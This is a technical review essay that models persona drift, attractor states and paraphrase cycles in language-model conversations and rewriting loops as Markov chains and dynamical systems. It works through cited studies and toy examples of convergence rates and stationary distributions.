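# Dynamical-systems models of persona drift and attractor states in long language-model conversations

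## How a conversation can be treated as a dynamical system

A dynamical system is a set of possible states together with a rule that takes each state to the next one. Textbooks apply the idea to planets, pendulums and animal populations, and researchers now also apply it to language models because long conversations with them often change in regular ways. A model may gradually move out of the character or role it showed at the start, which researchers call persona drift. Two instances of one model, left to talk to each other, may end up in a recognisable state however the conversation began. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reviews cases of both, including persona drift within eight rounds of conversation and the "spiritual bliss" state of paired copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

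If a conversation is a dynamical system of a simple kind, its first few turns should be enough to calculate how fast it will drift and where it will end. The same vocabulary can also express a much weaker claim, because anyone can read a finished transcript and call its final state an attractor. Distinguishing prediction from description requires exact definitions.

### The loop

A language model is a function that takes the text so far, split into tokens (short pieces, often a word or part of one), and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model. Repeating these steps produces a reply, and alternating replies form a conversation. The model's weights stay the same throughout, so this process differs from model collapse, which is the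 degradation caused by retraining models on model output.

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, wrote the loop down as a system that an outsider can steer. At step $t$ the state $x(t)$ is the whole sequence of tokens so far, and

$$x(t+1) = \begin{cases} x(t) + u(t) & \text{if someone outside supplies a token } u(t) \\ x(t) + x' & \text{otherwise, with } x' \text{ drawn from } P(\cdot \mid x(t)) \end{cases}$$

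where the plus sign means "append". Take a chat about holidays. The state is everything that the user and the model have written. The update rule is the instruction to append. The noise is the random draw, and because of it the same question brings up Lisbon on one day and Porto on the next. The outside input is the user's remark that she hates flying. A programmer can remove the noise by always taking the most probable token (greedy decoding). The growth stays, though: unlike the position of a pendulum, this state gets longer at every step.

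Appending is only one possible rule. A program could instead keep only the latest reply or a sliding window of recent text. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, treats this context-update rule as a separate part of the system, on a par with the model, because the same model receives different histories under different rules. It therefore makes more sense to look for attractors in the model and rule together than in the model alone.

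A fixed point is a state that the rule leaves unchanged. For example, a paragraph is a fixed point if a model asked to polish it returns it word for word. A cycle is a short sequence of states that repeats. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had the model Qwen2.5-7B repeatedly rephrase "We begin with a prologue". Its answers alternated between "We start with a prologue" and the original sentence.

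An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that a system approaches from many starting points and returns to after a small disturbance. Its basin is the set of starting points that lead to it. If two copies of a model end up thanking each other whether they started with tax policy or poetry, mutual thanks is a candidate attractor, and both openings lie in its basin. If a model returns a paragraph unchanged, but changing one comma makes later versions drift away and never return, the paragraph is a fixed point but not an attractor.

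Real text seldom repeats exactly, so all these terms must be applied with some tolerance. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence about the filibuster that GPT-4o-mini paraphrased repeatedly. The seventh and ninth versions differ by a single word ("a majority", "a simple majority"), and the eighth is worded rather differently. Most people would call this a cycle of length two, but a program that tests for identical strings would miss it.

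### A chain with two states

The natural model for a system with noise is a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its present state. Two states are enough to show how a Markov chain yields a rate and an end point.

Suppose a model plays a ship's cook, and a reader marks each of its replies 1 if it is out of role and 0 if it is in role. Let $a$ be the probability of leaving state 1 at the next turn (the cook comes back) and $b$ the probability of leaving state 0 (the cook slips). Write $p_t$ for the probability that the reply at turn $t$ is out of role. A reply can be out of role either because the previous one was and the model stayed there, or because the previous one was in role and the model slipped:

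$$p_{t+1} = (1-a)\,p_t + b\,(1-p_t) = b + (1-a-b)\,p_t .$$

The settled level $p^*$ is the one that this equation leaves unchanged. Setting $p_{t+1} = p_t = p^*$ gives

$$p^* = \frac{b}{a+b}.$$

This is the stationary distribution of the chain, the long-run share of turns in each state: $b/(a+b)$ out of role and $a/(a+b)$ in role. Subtracting $p^*$ from both sides of the first equation gives the speed:

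$$p_{t+1} - p^* = (1-a-b)\,(p_t - p^*), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p_t = p^* + (1-a-b)^t\,(p_0 - p^*).$$

Each turn multiplies the remaining distance by $1-a-b$, the second eigenvalue of the chain's transition matrix (the first is always 1). The half-life of the distance is therefore $\ln(1/2)/\ln|1-a-b|$ turns.

Now put in numbers. With $a = 0.10$ and $b = 0.05$, the settled share is 0.05/0.15, or one third. The second eigenvalue is 0.85 and the half-life 4.3 turns. Cut both probabilities to a fifth, $a = 0.02$ and $b = 0.01$, and the settled share is still one third, but the second eigenvalue is 0.97 and the half-life almost 23 turns. For a cook who starts in role:

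| Turn | Out of role, $a=0.10$, $b=0.05$ | Out of role, $a=0.02$, $b=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19% | 5% |
| 10 | 27% | 9% |
| 20 | 32% | 15% |
| 30 | 33% | 20% |
| Long run | 33% | 33% |

The rate of drift and its destination are thus separate facts, and a short experiment may reveal one without the other. For example, 100 ten-turn conversations from the slow chain, all starting in role, should contain about ten slips, enough for a rough estimate of $b$. But they contain only about 42 turns at which the cook is out of role and could come back. At 2% a turn, that gives fewer than one return on average. The experiment would therefore provide almost no information about $a$, which is needed to estimate the end point.

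The second eigenvalue is 0 when $a + b = 1$. The present label then has no effect on the next one, and the chain settles in a single turn. The eigenvalue is negative when $a + b$ exceeds 1, as with a model that slips, apologises, behaves for one reply and slips again. When $a = b = 1$, the labels alternate forever and $p_t$ never settles.

Individual conversations keep switching in and out of role long after the overall share in each state has stopped changing. In the fast chain, a conversation stays out of role for an average of ten turns at a time and in role for an average of twenty. Every conversation ends out of role and stays there only if $a = 0$, but a very small $a$ looks the same as zero over the number of turns most people observe.

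### The whole context as the state

Can one use the complete text as the state and skip the hand-made labels? In principle yes, and the result is always a Markov chain. A model has a finite context window, a maximum number of tokens that it can take in, and the probabilities of the next token depend on what is in the window and on nothing else. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, worked this out in detail. With a vocabulary of $T$ tokens and a window of $K$, the states are all sequences of one to $K$ tokens, and there are

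$$T + T^2 + \dots + T^K = \frac{T\,(T^K - 1)}{T - 1}$$

of them. A step appends a token and, once the window is full, deletes the oldest one. From each state the chain can therefore move to only $T$ others, and almost every entry in the table of transition probabilities is zero.

Zekri and colleagues prove that this chain has exactly one stationary distribution $\pi$, whatever the prompt. They also bound the distance to it. For $n \ge K$ steps, the probability of being in state $j$ after starting in state $i$ satisfies

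$$\left|(Q^n)_{ij} - \pi_j\right| \le (1 - 2\varepsilon)^{\lfloor n/K \rfloor - 1},$$

where $Q$ is the table of transition probabilities and $\varepsilon$ is the smallest probability of getting from any one full window to any other in $K$ steps. On a toy model with two tokens and a window of three, which has 14 states, they could compute everything. At temperature 1 (temperature is the setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities before the draw) the toy settled in about 300 steps. At temperature 2 it took about 30, and at 0.2 it had not settled after a million.

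This result gives almost no information about a conversation of 30 turns, so it does not prove that all conversations with a model end in the same place.

An ordinary conversation is too short for the bound to constrain it. Each step is a token, and the bound applies only from $n = K$. The exponent stays at zero until $n$ reaches $2K$, so until then the right-hand side equals 1, a bound that any two probabilities satisfy. GPT-4o-mini has a window of 128,000 tokens, and a conversation of thirty 300-token turns fills only 9,000 of them, or 7%. Until the window fills, the text only grows, so the chain can't visit any state twice, and an ordinary conversation has no fixed points or cycles at the level of whole contexts.

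The bound on the convergence rate is worse. From any full window, the probabilities of reaching all the full windows must add up to 1, so the smallest is at most $1/T^K$, where $T^K$ is the number of full windows. For GPT-3, Zekri and colleagues put the number of non-zero entries in the table at about $10^{9632}$, which implies well over $10^{9600}$ full windows. That puts $\varepsilon$ below $10^{-9600}$, so the bound takes more than $10^{9599}$ windows of text to fall by half. The paper's convergence curves for three real language models assume $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, which is impossible at that size. Actual convergence may be far quicker than the bound, but the theorem gives no reason to think so.

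Nobody can describe the end state either, because $\pi$ is far too large to compute. Zekri and colleagues suggest that a model that reaches it should fall into a deterministic loop of repetitions, a failure that users know well. This seems doubtful, because the proof requires every token to have a nonzero probability at every step, and such a chain eventually leaves any loop. Repetition is better understood as a region where the chain stays for a long time. Any attractor in such a system is similar. With a single stationary distribution, the starting point eventually stops mattering, so separate basins can be long-lived but not permanent. Greedy decoding, or the common practice of discarding improbable tokens before sampling, sets some probabilities to zero. A single stationary distribution is then no longer guaranteed, and permanent basins become possible.

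### Choosing a smaller state

Researchers therefore have to choose which reduced state to track. Ko and Geiping turn each reply into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers placed so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Kaplanski sorts embeddings of recent text into a few clusters and records the cluster. Others record the answer to a yes-or-no question about each turn. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, calls the embedding a projection, because the loop runs on text and nothing shows that the embedding space is the loop's true state space.

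The reduced state need not be Markov, even though the full context is. The labels form a Markov chain if all transcripts that share a label have the same probabilities for the next label. For example, the ship's cook may be in role at turn 12 in two transcripts, giving both the label 0, even though one has been steady since the start and the other contains eight turns of lapses. Those lapses are still in the model's input when it generates its next reply, so there is no reason to expect the same chance of a slip in both transcripts.

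Differences between conversations can cause the same problem even when history has no effect. Suppose half of all conversations slip with probability 0.01 per turn and the other half with probability 0.09, perhaps because the users differ. The average risk at the first turn is 5%, and a single chain fitted to that average predicts that 36% of conversations will last 20 turns without a slip, when in fact 48% will. The average risk among those survivors is only about 2.3%, because most of the high-risk conversations have already slipped. An analyst might conclude that models become more stable with time, even though the risk within each conversation stayed constant.

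It is at least easy to check whether the label captures enough. In the fast chain, a reply that is out of role now should be out of role again two turns later with probability $(1-a)^2 + ab = 0.815$. If the frequency in the transcripts is 0.9, the label has left out something that matters, and the chain's forecasts will be wrong in proportion to the gap.

### Three ways to run the loop

How much history can leak past a label depends on the experiment, and researchers use the word "attractor" for loops of quite different kinds.

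In rewriting without memory, each call to the model receives only a fixed instruction and the previous output. Tacheny writes this as $a_{t+1} = F(a_t)$, where $F$ wraps the text in a prompt and runs the model. Here the latest text is the whole state, so Geng and colleagues get a Markov chain by construction. They divide its states into transient ones, which the chain eventually leaves for good, and recurrent classes, which are groups of states that the chain never leaves once inside. They note that there may be more than one recurrent class, so two seed sentences may settle into different cycles.

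In self-play with growing history, two instances of the same model converse, and each receives the exchange so far. The state is the transcript, which never recurs because it grows with every turn. Only features of the replies, such as their tone or subject, can settle. A two-state Markov chain fitted to self-play is therefore an approximation, because it predicts the next state from the current one alone, while every earlier turn can still influence the next reply.

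In a conversation with a user, the user's messages add the term $u(t)$. If they influence the conversation more than its own past does, the conversation is a driven system, and its course may reflect the user more than the model. For example, a user who keeps steering towards grief will get a conversation about grief. One could treat the user as part of the system and model both parties together, but nobody has a probability distribution for the user's next message, whereas the language model provides one for its own. Experimenters can avoid this problem by using a fixed script of user messages, but their results are then shown only for that script.

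### What would show that an end state is an attractor

The definition of an attractor implies three tests. Conversations that start differently should reach the same end state, a conversation pushed out of that state should return to it, and a conversation in that state should still be there if the run continues for much longer.

Much of the literature uses a weaker definition of an attractor. Tacheny defines it as the average position of any stretch of a run in which successive outputs stay similar enough. One run from one starting point is then enough to identify an attractor, and the word means little more than that the run stayed in one place for a while. Tacheny acknowledges that the definitions are operational and concern finite runs.

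Ko and Geiping ran self-play debates on 20 topics, mostly for 20 turns, and found that each model's final replies clustered in their own region of embedding space. The same regions appeared under neutral roles and, for selected settings, across three random seeds. The analysis first subtracts each topic's average embedding, so the convergence is in manner rather than subject matter. They call these regions "attractor-like basins" only by analogy, which is appropriate because the self-play runs contain no deliberate disturbance.

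Kaplanski disturbed 30-step loops on GPT-4o-mini by inserting text that looked like a natural continuation. Two undisturbed runs from the same prompt ended in different clusters about 35% of the time because of random sampling alone. Injecting 400 tokens raised that rate to about 67%, so roughly half of the disagreement seen after an injection was already present without one.

How often the loop returned to its starting cluster depended on how much text it retained. When it kept only the latest 12,000 characters, 36% of runs had left their starting cluster after the 400-token injection and were still outside it at the end. When it kept everything, the share passed 50% at about the same injection length and reached 75 to 80% by 1,500 tokens. With the shorter memory, the injected text dropped out of the context within 10 to 15 steps, so some of the apparent pull of an attractor may be the deletion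 of that text. The test is even less informative for memoryless rewriting. If the injected text replaces the state, it becomes a new starting point, and the test shows only which basin that point lies in.

Running a conversation for longer can also change the conclusions. With full history, Kaplanski found that loops stayed in the cluster where the injection had put them 51% of the time after 1,500 injected tokens but only 32% of the time after 2,000, so a larger injection seemed to hold less well. After fifty more steps, the figures were 53% and 46%, and the uncertainty interval for the difference included zero. Most of the strange result came from stopping at step 30. Similarly, the slow role-play chain above has a half-life of almost 23 turns, so a 20-turn experiment would end before the drift had covered half its distance.

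## Repeated rewriting of one text: cycles, fixed points and chains that do not settle

A Markov chain fitted to a conversation can fail because the model still receives all the earlier turns. Rewriting without memory avoids this problem because the latest version of the text is the whole state, so it should be the easiest case for forecasting the drift of model-written text with a Markov chain. Geng and colleagues describe the loop with a transition kernel $P(s' \mid s)$, the probability that sentence $s$ is rewritten as $s'$ under a given model, prompt and sampling setting.

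### Paraphrases that alternate

Wang and colleagues had language models repeatedly paraphrase 1,000 English sentences and 300 paragraphs, all written by people. Eight models paraphrased the English sentences. In each of 15 rounds, the program generated ten candidate paraphrases and passed the most probable one to the next round.

They measured the edit distance $d$ between two versions by counting the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other, then dividing by the length. The distance is 0 for identical texts and 1 for texts with nothing in common. Their score for a two-step cycle is $\tau = 1 - \bar{d}$, where $\bar{d}$ is the average distance between each version, from the third on, and the one two rounds before it. English scores ranged from 0.60 for Llama-3-70B to 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B.

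The score alone can't identify a cycle, because a model that returned its input unchanged would score a perfect 1. A grid of the distances between all pairs of versions is better evidence. Its alternating light and dark stripes show that even-numbered versions resemble one another, as do odd-numbered versions, and that the two groups differ.

One published chain begins with a paragraph on why Australia is the best country in the world. Through all seven published rounds, the odd-numbered versions have "fair compensation" and people who "demonstrate their abilities", while the even-numbered ones have "fair pay" and people who "showcase their talents". The claim also weakens, so that by the fifth version Australia is "often regarded as one of the best countries", and it stays that way. A text's wording can therefore cycle while its content drifts, and a high $\tau$ does not reveal the drift.

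To explain the two-step cycles, Wang and colleagues point to self-reinforcement, the tendency of models to favour and amplify certain forms of text, and to the invertibility of paraphrasing (if B is a paraphrase of A, then A is a paraphrase of B). The second idea can be turned into a short argument. Suppose that a model scores every pair of texts for how well one paraphrases the other, that the score is the same in both directions, and that the model always moves to the best-scoring text other than the current one. Each move then scores at least as high as the one before, because going back is always an option. With finitely many texts, the scores must eventually stop rising, and then, ties aside, the best move is to go back, so every chain ends in a cycle of length two.

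Measurements suggest that real models' scoring becomes nearly symmetric as the chain proceeds. Wang and colleagues tracked perplexity, which is low when a text is predictable to a model. At first, the earlier version was hard to predict from the later one. After several rounds, it was almost as predictable as the later version was from the earlier one, and both perplexities had fallen and levelled off. Part of the fall may come from selecting the most probable candidate at each round.

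In their best test of the explanation, they included the previous version in the prompt alongside the current one and asked for something different from both. The cycle lengthened to three steps, as one would expect if the model returns to the nearest wording that the instruction still permits. The tests on other invertible tasks are less informative because the experimenters alternate the direction themselves, which builds in a period of two. Translation back and forth scored 0.87, and switching between formal and informal style scored 0.65.

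The cycle was hard to break. It persisted when the program chose at random among four prompts, although these were close in meaning ("paraphrase", "rephrase", "rewrite", "polish"). It also persisted when four models took turns, which suggests that the preferred wordings are partly shared between models. A longer prompt with instructions to vary vocabulary and syntax lowered the score from 0.80 to 0.67. Editing 5% of the text after every round lowered it from 0.77 to 0.73 when the edits replaced words with synonyms and to 0.62 when they swapped words around. Because the edits were repeated every round, the experiment shows that the cycle can withstand steady noise, but not whether a chain would return to its cycle after a single disturbance.

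### When the instruction lets the text stand

A model asked to paraphrase a text is not allowed to return it unchanged. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) allowed this in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, where they had GPT-5.5 refine 50 abstracts of machine-learning papers for ten rounds. They instructed the model to keep any sentence that was already optimal and to avoid needless synonyms. At temperature 0, every abstract reached a version that the model returned unchanged, after 2.6 rounds on average. At the default temperature, 94% of the abstracts did, after 4.66 rounds on average.

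The average size of the edits at round $t$ fell along the curve

$$\Delta_t \approx 0.0585\,e^{-0.923\,t} + 0.007$$

at the default temperature. Each round thus removed about 60% of the excess over a small floor. This looks like the exponential approach of the two-state chain, with 0.40 in the place of the second eigenvalue. But the curve has three adjustable parameters and summarises ten averages, and Wu and colleagues did not use it to predict rounds or abstracts outside the fit. Small edits also say nothing about a common destination. An abstract on robotics and one on genetics each keep their own content, so there are many fixed points, and the starting text selects which one the chain reaches.

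These fixed points are also not permanent under sampling. At the default temperature, 94% of chains returned an unchanged text in some round but only 56% did in the last, so many must have stopped changing and then started again. At temperature 0, 92% returned an unchanged text in the last round.

Tacheny tested the role of the instruction more directly by giving one model, deepseek-r1:8b, two prompts and the same opening sentence, "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations." One prompt was to make the text slightly more natural and fluent while keeping exactly the same meaning. The other was to summarise the text and then negate its main idea "in an abstract way". Each loop ran for 50 steps at temperature 0.8.

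Under the rewriting prompt, successive sentences had similarities of 0.82 to 0.95 on a scale calibrated to human judgements, and similarity to the opening sentence levelled off near 0.75. Tacheny calls this loop contractive. In the exploratory loop, which used the negation prompt, successive similarities mostly fluctuated between 0.2 and 0.6, similarity to the opening sentence stayed mostly below 0.2, and the clustering procedure found no stable region. Both loops used the same model, so the prompt is the obvious cause of the difference.

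The claim that the rewriting loop found an attractor is much weaker. No sentence in its published sequence occurs twice. Despite the instruction to preserve the meaning exactly, the mention of generations disappears, and around step 20 a "shared emotional vocabulary" appears that was not in the original. The number of attractors depends on the cluster radius the analyst chooses, with five at the smallest setting, two at the middle one and one at the largest. Tacheny reports that the clusters grow steadily tighter at every setting, but at the smallest radius the spread rises from 0.04 in the third cluster to 0.097 in the fourth. The text stayed on the subject of music, but it is hard to tell from one chain whether it was converging on anything.

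Tacheny also concludes that the instruction, rather than the model, controls the type of behaviour. An experiment with one model can't establish that, and Kaplanski's results count against it. Using GPT-4o-mini and the same two kinds of instruction, Kaplanski classed paraphrasing as oscillatory and summarise-and-negate as absorbing, meaning that it collapsed into text of little variety. The two studies used different models, exact prompts and measures, so the disagreement could have several causes. Still, the kind of task is evidently not enough to predict how the loop will behave.

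A loop can run without any instruction to rewrite. In *Self-Replicating Prompts for Large Language Models*, Stenzel, Zorn and colleagues repeatedly sent three small models their own last output as if it were a user's message. TinyDolphin, which began with a random string of letters and numbers, was soon thanking itself and offering further help. The researchers counted a text as self-replicating only after it had recurred several times at a regular interval. The smallest model, a Qwen with half a billion parameters, reached that point after a median of 13 steps and TinyDolphin after 21. Mistral 7B took 191 on average and often broke out of shorter runs of repetition. Its wording kept varying between "essential" and "vital" while the message stayed the same. This end state is closer to a persona than to a fixed text, so an exact-match test would miss much of it.

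### Sampling and exact repetition

Geng and colleagues did use exact matches, which makes the effect of randomness easy to see. They took the first sentences of 450 documents (150 each from book summaries, film scripts and BBC news) and had four models rephrase them 50 times. For each chain, they recorded the first recurrence time, which is the first step that repeats a sentence the chain has already produced.

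Under greedy decoding, the same input always gives the same output (apart from small hardware effects), so if step 9 repeats step 7, the chain will alternate between the same two sentences forever. Most greedy chains reached a fixed point or a short cycle within a few steps.

Whether a sentence is recurrent or transient can depend on the model. Starting from "We begin with a prologue", Qwen2.5-7B alternates between "begin" and "start" and keeps returning to the opening sentence, which therefore belongs to the recurrent class. From the same opening, Llama-3.1-8B alternates between "The story commences with a prologue" and "The narrative begins with a prologue". It never returns to the opening sentence, which is a transient state for Llama.

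The two models differ more when sampled at temperature 0.7. Qwen was still alternating between "begin" and "start" at step 50. Llama expanded its sentence from five words to 36, with phrases such as "essential background information" and "a solid foundation" for later events, although the prompt asked only for a rephrasing that preserved the meaning. Across all three collections, sampled chains produced many more distinct sentences than greedy ones.

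A first recurrence also means much less under sampling, because the next draw after a repeated sentence may produce a new one. Suppose that a model alternates between two sentences but fails to switch with probability 0.05 at each step. The second eigenvalue of the transition matrix is then $-0.9$. Versions two steps apart are still identical 90.5% of the time, so a score like $\tau$ stays high. But if we use the starting sentence to predict which sentence appears at a later step, our advantage over chance halves every 6.6 steps and is almost gone by step 50.

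*On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* (2026) proves that the influence of the starting text decays exponentially under repeated rewriting, at a rate set by the spectral gap, defined there as 1 minus the second eigenvalue. The theorem assumes a reversible chain with a known target distribution and no negative eigenvalues. An alternating paraphrase chain has an eigenvalue at or near $-1$, so the theorem does not cover the behaviour that Wang and colleagues found.

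Wang and colleagues' temperature experiment seems to conflict with the results on sampling. GPT-4o-mini kept its two-step cycle at temperatures of 0.6, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5, with larger differences between versions, and produced nonsense at higher temperatures. Two features of the method make the cycle look more stable. It uses edit distance, which counts near repeats, whereas Geng and colleagues count only identical strings. The default procedure also passes on the most probable of ten candidates, which removes much of the randomness that a high temperature adds. When Wang and colleagues passed on a random candidate instead, the periodicity fell.

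Length should matter too, because exact repetition requires every token to repeat. If each token has a 98% chance of repeating, a 20-token sentence comes back intact 67% of the time and a 100-token paragraph only 13%. The data roughly fit this. For GPT-4o-mini with sampling on book summaries, the correlation between seed length and the number of distinct outputs was 0.64, and each extra word was associated with about one more distinct sentence. For film scripts, the correlation was only 0.23. Whole paragraphs seldom repeated within 50 steps, but some sentences inside them did, including "Hooray for best friends!", which stayed the same in every round.

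At a given temperature, a loop tends to look more settled when its state is defined more coarsely. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) cites an extreme case from other researchers, in which 700 loops that turned text into images and back converged on 12 visual motifs across seven temperature settings.

### Five hundred steps

Fifty steps might be too few for the sampled chains to settle, so Geng and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini for 500 steps from all 450 seeds, at temperature 0.7. The mean number of distinct sentences rose from 24 at step 50 to 104 at step 500 for film scripts, from 24 to 106 for book summaries, and from 31 to 163 for news. Between steps 451 and 500, 66 to 76% of the chains still produced at least one new sentence. Only 5 to 11% had narrowed to three sentences or fewer.

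New sentences became rarer over time. About half of the outputs were new in the first 50 steps. After that, roughly one in six was new for scripts and book summaries, and one in three for news. Individual chains also varied widely around the means. Half of the book-summary chains produced fewer than 72 distinct sentences in total.

A chain that has reached its stationary distribution can still produce new sentences if that distribution includes a great many rare ones. Continued novelty therefore doesn't show that most of these chains lack a stationary distribution or are far from reaching one. Testing for either requires checking whether the shares of the common sentences stay the same over time.

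### What the fitted chain predicts

Geng and colleagues checked this by estimating a transition kernel from the first 250 steps of each chain and comparing its predictions with the last 250. They treated each sentence that occurred at least five times in the first 250 steps as its own state (about ten or eleven per chain) and grouped all others into a single "tail" state.

The first prediction used Kac's formula, by which a settled chain returns to state $i$ every $1/\pi_i$ steps on average, where $\pi_i$ is the state's stationary share. A sentence that fills a tenth of the steps should therefore recur about every ten steps. The second prediction used the stationary distribution to forecast how much time the chain would spend in each state. They scored this forecast by total variation distance, the share of steps that must be reassigned to make the forecast match the outcome, and compared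 it with a naive forecast that reuses the frequencies from the first half.

| Seeds | Return times, log correlation | Distance, stationary distribution | Distance, past frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film scripts | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Book summaries | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| News | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.26 |

The kernel predicts return times moderately well, but its stationary distribution is a worse guide to the second half than a simple tally of the first. There is a mathematical reason why it could hardly have won. Let $N_{ij}$ be the number of observed moves from state $i$ to state $j$, and $n_i$ the number of departures from $i$. The plain estimate of the kernel is $\hat P_{ij} = N_{ij}/n_i$, so

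$$\sum_i n_i \hat P_{ij} = \sum_i N_{ij} = \text{arrivals at } j.$$

In a single run, the number of times the chain enters a state and the number of times it leaves differ by at most one. The observed state frequencies therefore match the stationary distribution of the fitted kernel to within one visit.

The two forecasts in the table differ almost entirely because of a technical adjustment. Before fitting, Geng and colleagues added half a count to every possible transition so that none would have a probability of zero. The stationary distribution is therefore a slightly smoothed copy of the past frequencies, and the smoothing made its forecast worse. The success with return times also calls for caution, because it shows that sentences common in the first half tended to remain common in the second. Dividing one by the past frequency would presumably have predicted the return times about as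 well.

The adjustment also makes the estimated speed unreliable. Geng and colleagues report spectral gaps (1 minus the absolute value of the second eigenvalue) of 0.30 to 0.41. They describe the gap as narrow and conclude that the chains had not settled after 500 steps. But a gap of 0.30 means a second eigenvalue of 0.70 in absolute value and a half-life of less than two steps, so a chain that followed this kernel would settle within about twenty steps. The true chains could be much slower. With about twelve states, the adjustment adds about six artificial transitions out of each state, which is more than the real number for a sentence that occurred five times. These transitions connect every state to every other and make the chain look faster than it is.

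Using past frequencies as the prediction gave errors of 0.25 to 0.33, which is some evidence that the chains were still moving. Part of that error is due to chance, since two independent samples of 250 from the same twelve equally likely states would differ by about 0.12 on average, and by more if successive draws are correlated, as they are here. The test also leaves out chains with fewer than three common sentences, so it excludes clean two-sentence cycles, the best candidates for an attractor.

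A stationary distribution fitted to one run shows how often the text was in each state during that run. Calling the distribution's peak an attractor implies that the text will also be found there later, but the Markov model provides no evidence for this beyond the visit counts.

A kernel can add information when it combines many short runs that have not yet settled. In the faster of the two ship's-cook chains, conversations that start in role are out of role in about 18% of their first ten turns. Using the tally as a long-run forecast would give 18%, whereas the transition probabilities give the correct value of one third. Sentence chains can rarely be pooled this way, because a chain that starts from a news report and one that starts from a film script hardly ever visit the same sentence. Pooling them requires a coarser state that is defined for every text, such as how positive or how difficult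 the text is. Experiments in which models play the telephone game measure properties of this kind.

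## Transmission chains and the prediction that they end at the model's prior

In a transmission chain, as in the telephone game, each participant receives only the previous participant's version of a message and passes on their own. A language model that repeatedly rewrites its own output without memory is one example. For the loops described so far, the only way to find out where a chain ended was to run it, but a theory from psychology predicts the end in advance. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, proved that a chain of learners who reason by probability theory ends at their prior, the probabilities they assign to the possible answers before they receive any message. If language models reasoned this way, one could measure a model's prior and forecast the end of a chain without running it.

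### Why the chain ends at the prior

Griffiths and Kalish wanted to explain why human languages share so many features. Each generation learns its language from the utterances of the generation before, a process linguists call iterated learning. In their model, each learner receives data $d$ (some utterances), chooses a hypothesis $h$ about the language that produced them, and uses $h$ to generate new data for the next learner.

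The learner weighs the hypotheses by Bayes' rule:

$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}, \qquad P(d) = \sum_h P(d \mid h)\,P(h).$$

Here $P(h)$ is the prior, $P(d \mid h)$ is the probability that hypothesis $h$ would produce the data, and $P(h \mid d)$ is the posterior, the learner's probability for $h$ after seeing the data. Suppose that the learner then samples, choosing each hypothesis with a probability equal to its posterior. If the previous learner held hypothesis $j$, the next one will hold hypothesis $i$ with probability

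$$q_{ij} = \sum_d P(i \mid d)\,P(d \mid j).$$

This is a Markov chain on hypotheses. To see that the prior is its stationary distribution, suppose that one learner holds each hypothesis with exactly its prior probability. For the next learner, the probability of hypothesis $i$ is

$$\sum_j q_{ij}P(j) = \sum_d P(i \mid d)\sum_j P(d \mid j)P(j) = \sum_d P(i \mid d)P(d) = \sum_d P(d \mid i)P(i) = P(i).$$

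The inner sum is $P(d)$, the next step uses Bayes' rule, and the last step holds because the probabilities of all possible data under hypothesis $i$ add up to 1. Intuitively, the starting message's influence fades because it enters the chain only once, while the prior influences every learner's choice.

The proof assumes that all learners share the same prior and that each is right about how the previous learner generated the data. For the chain to approach the prior from any starting point, it must also be able to get from every hypothesis to every other and must not alternate with a fixed period. Under these conditions, the amount of data passed on affects only how fast the chain approaches the prior. Statisticians already used the same procedure, called Gibbs sampling, to draw samples from distributions that are hard to calculate.

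People seem to fit the theory fairly well, at least in simple tasks. In *Iterated Learning* (Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky, 2007), participants learned a mathematical function from the previous participant's answers. The chains converged on the participants' biases. Whatever function a chain started with, it tended towards a few preferred forms, such as a straight line sloping upwards.

### A rumour about a restaurant

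Suppose people pass on a rumour about a restaurant, which is either good or bad. Everyone starts with a 60% probability that it is good. Each person hears one remark, settles on an opinion and makes one remark to the next person. Half the remarks are neutral, such as "the restaurant opens at six". The other half are verdicts, which match the speaker's opinion 95% of the time.

A neutral remark leaves the listener's probability of "good" at 60%. Praise raises it to $0.57/0.59$, or 97%, and criticism lowers it to $0.03/0.41$, or 7%. If we average over the remarks that each kind of speaker makes, a person who thinks the restaurant is bad has a 36% chance of being followed by one who thinks it is good, and the opposite change has a 24% chance. The stationary share of "good" is therefore $0.359/(0.359+0.239)$, or 60%, which equals the prior.

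The second eigenvalue is $1 - 0.359 - 0.239 = 0.40$, so each listener removes about 60% of the remaining distance to the prior. If the first speaker is sure that the restaurant is bad, the next four people think it is good with probabilities of 36%, 50%, 56% and 58%. The numbers come from Griffiths and Kalish's two-language example, with opinions in place of languages. The theory therefore predicts both where the chain will end up and how quickly it will get there.

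### Learners who take the best guess

The result changes when learners choose the most probable hypothesis instead of sampling. In the restaurant example, everyone who hears a neutral remark or praise concludes that the restaurant is good, and everyone who hears criticism concludes that it is bad. The chain moves from "good" to "bad" only after mistaken criticism, which happens 2.5% of the time, but moves from "bad" to "good" 52.5% of the time. In the long run, $0.525/0.55$, or about 95%, of learners believe the restaurant is good.

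| Prior probability of "good" | Sampling | Best guess, half the remarks neutral | Best guess, no neutral remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 95% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% | 50% |
| 99% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

Choosing the best guess can therefore amplify a weak bias or erase a strong one, depending on what people say to each other. Over a wide range, the exact prior makes no difference. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away*, a study of language change, reviews this contrast between the two kinds of learner. It also explains that when members of a chain have different priors, the stronger biases tend to dominate, so one can't simply average the priors.

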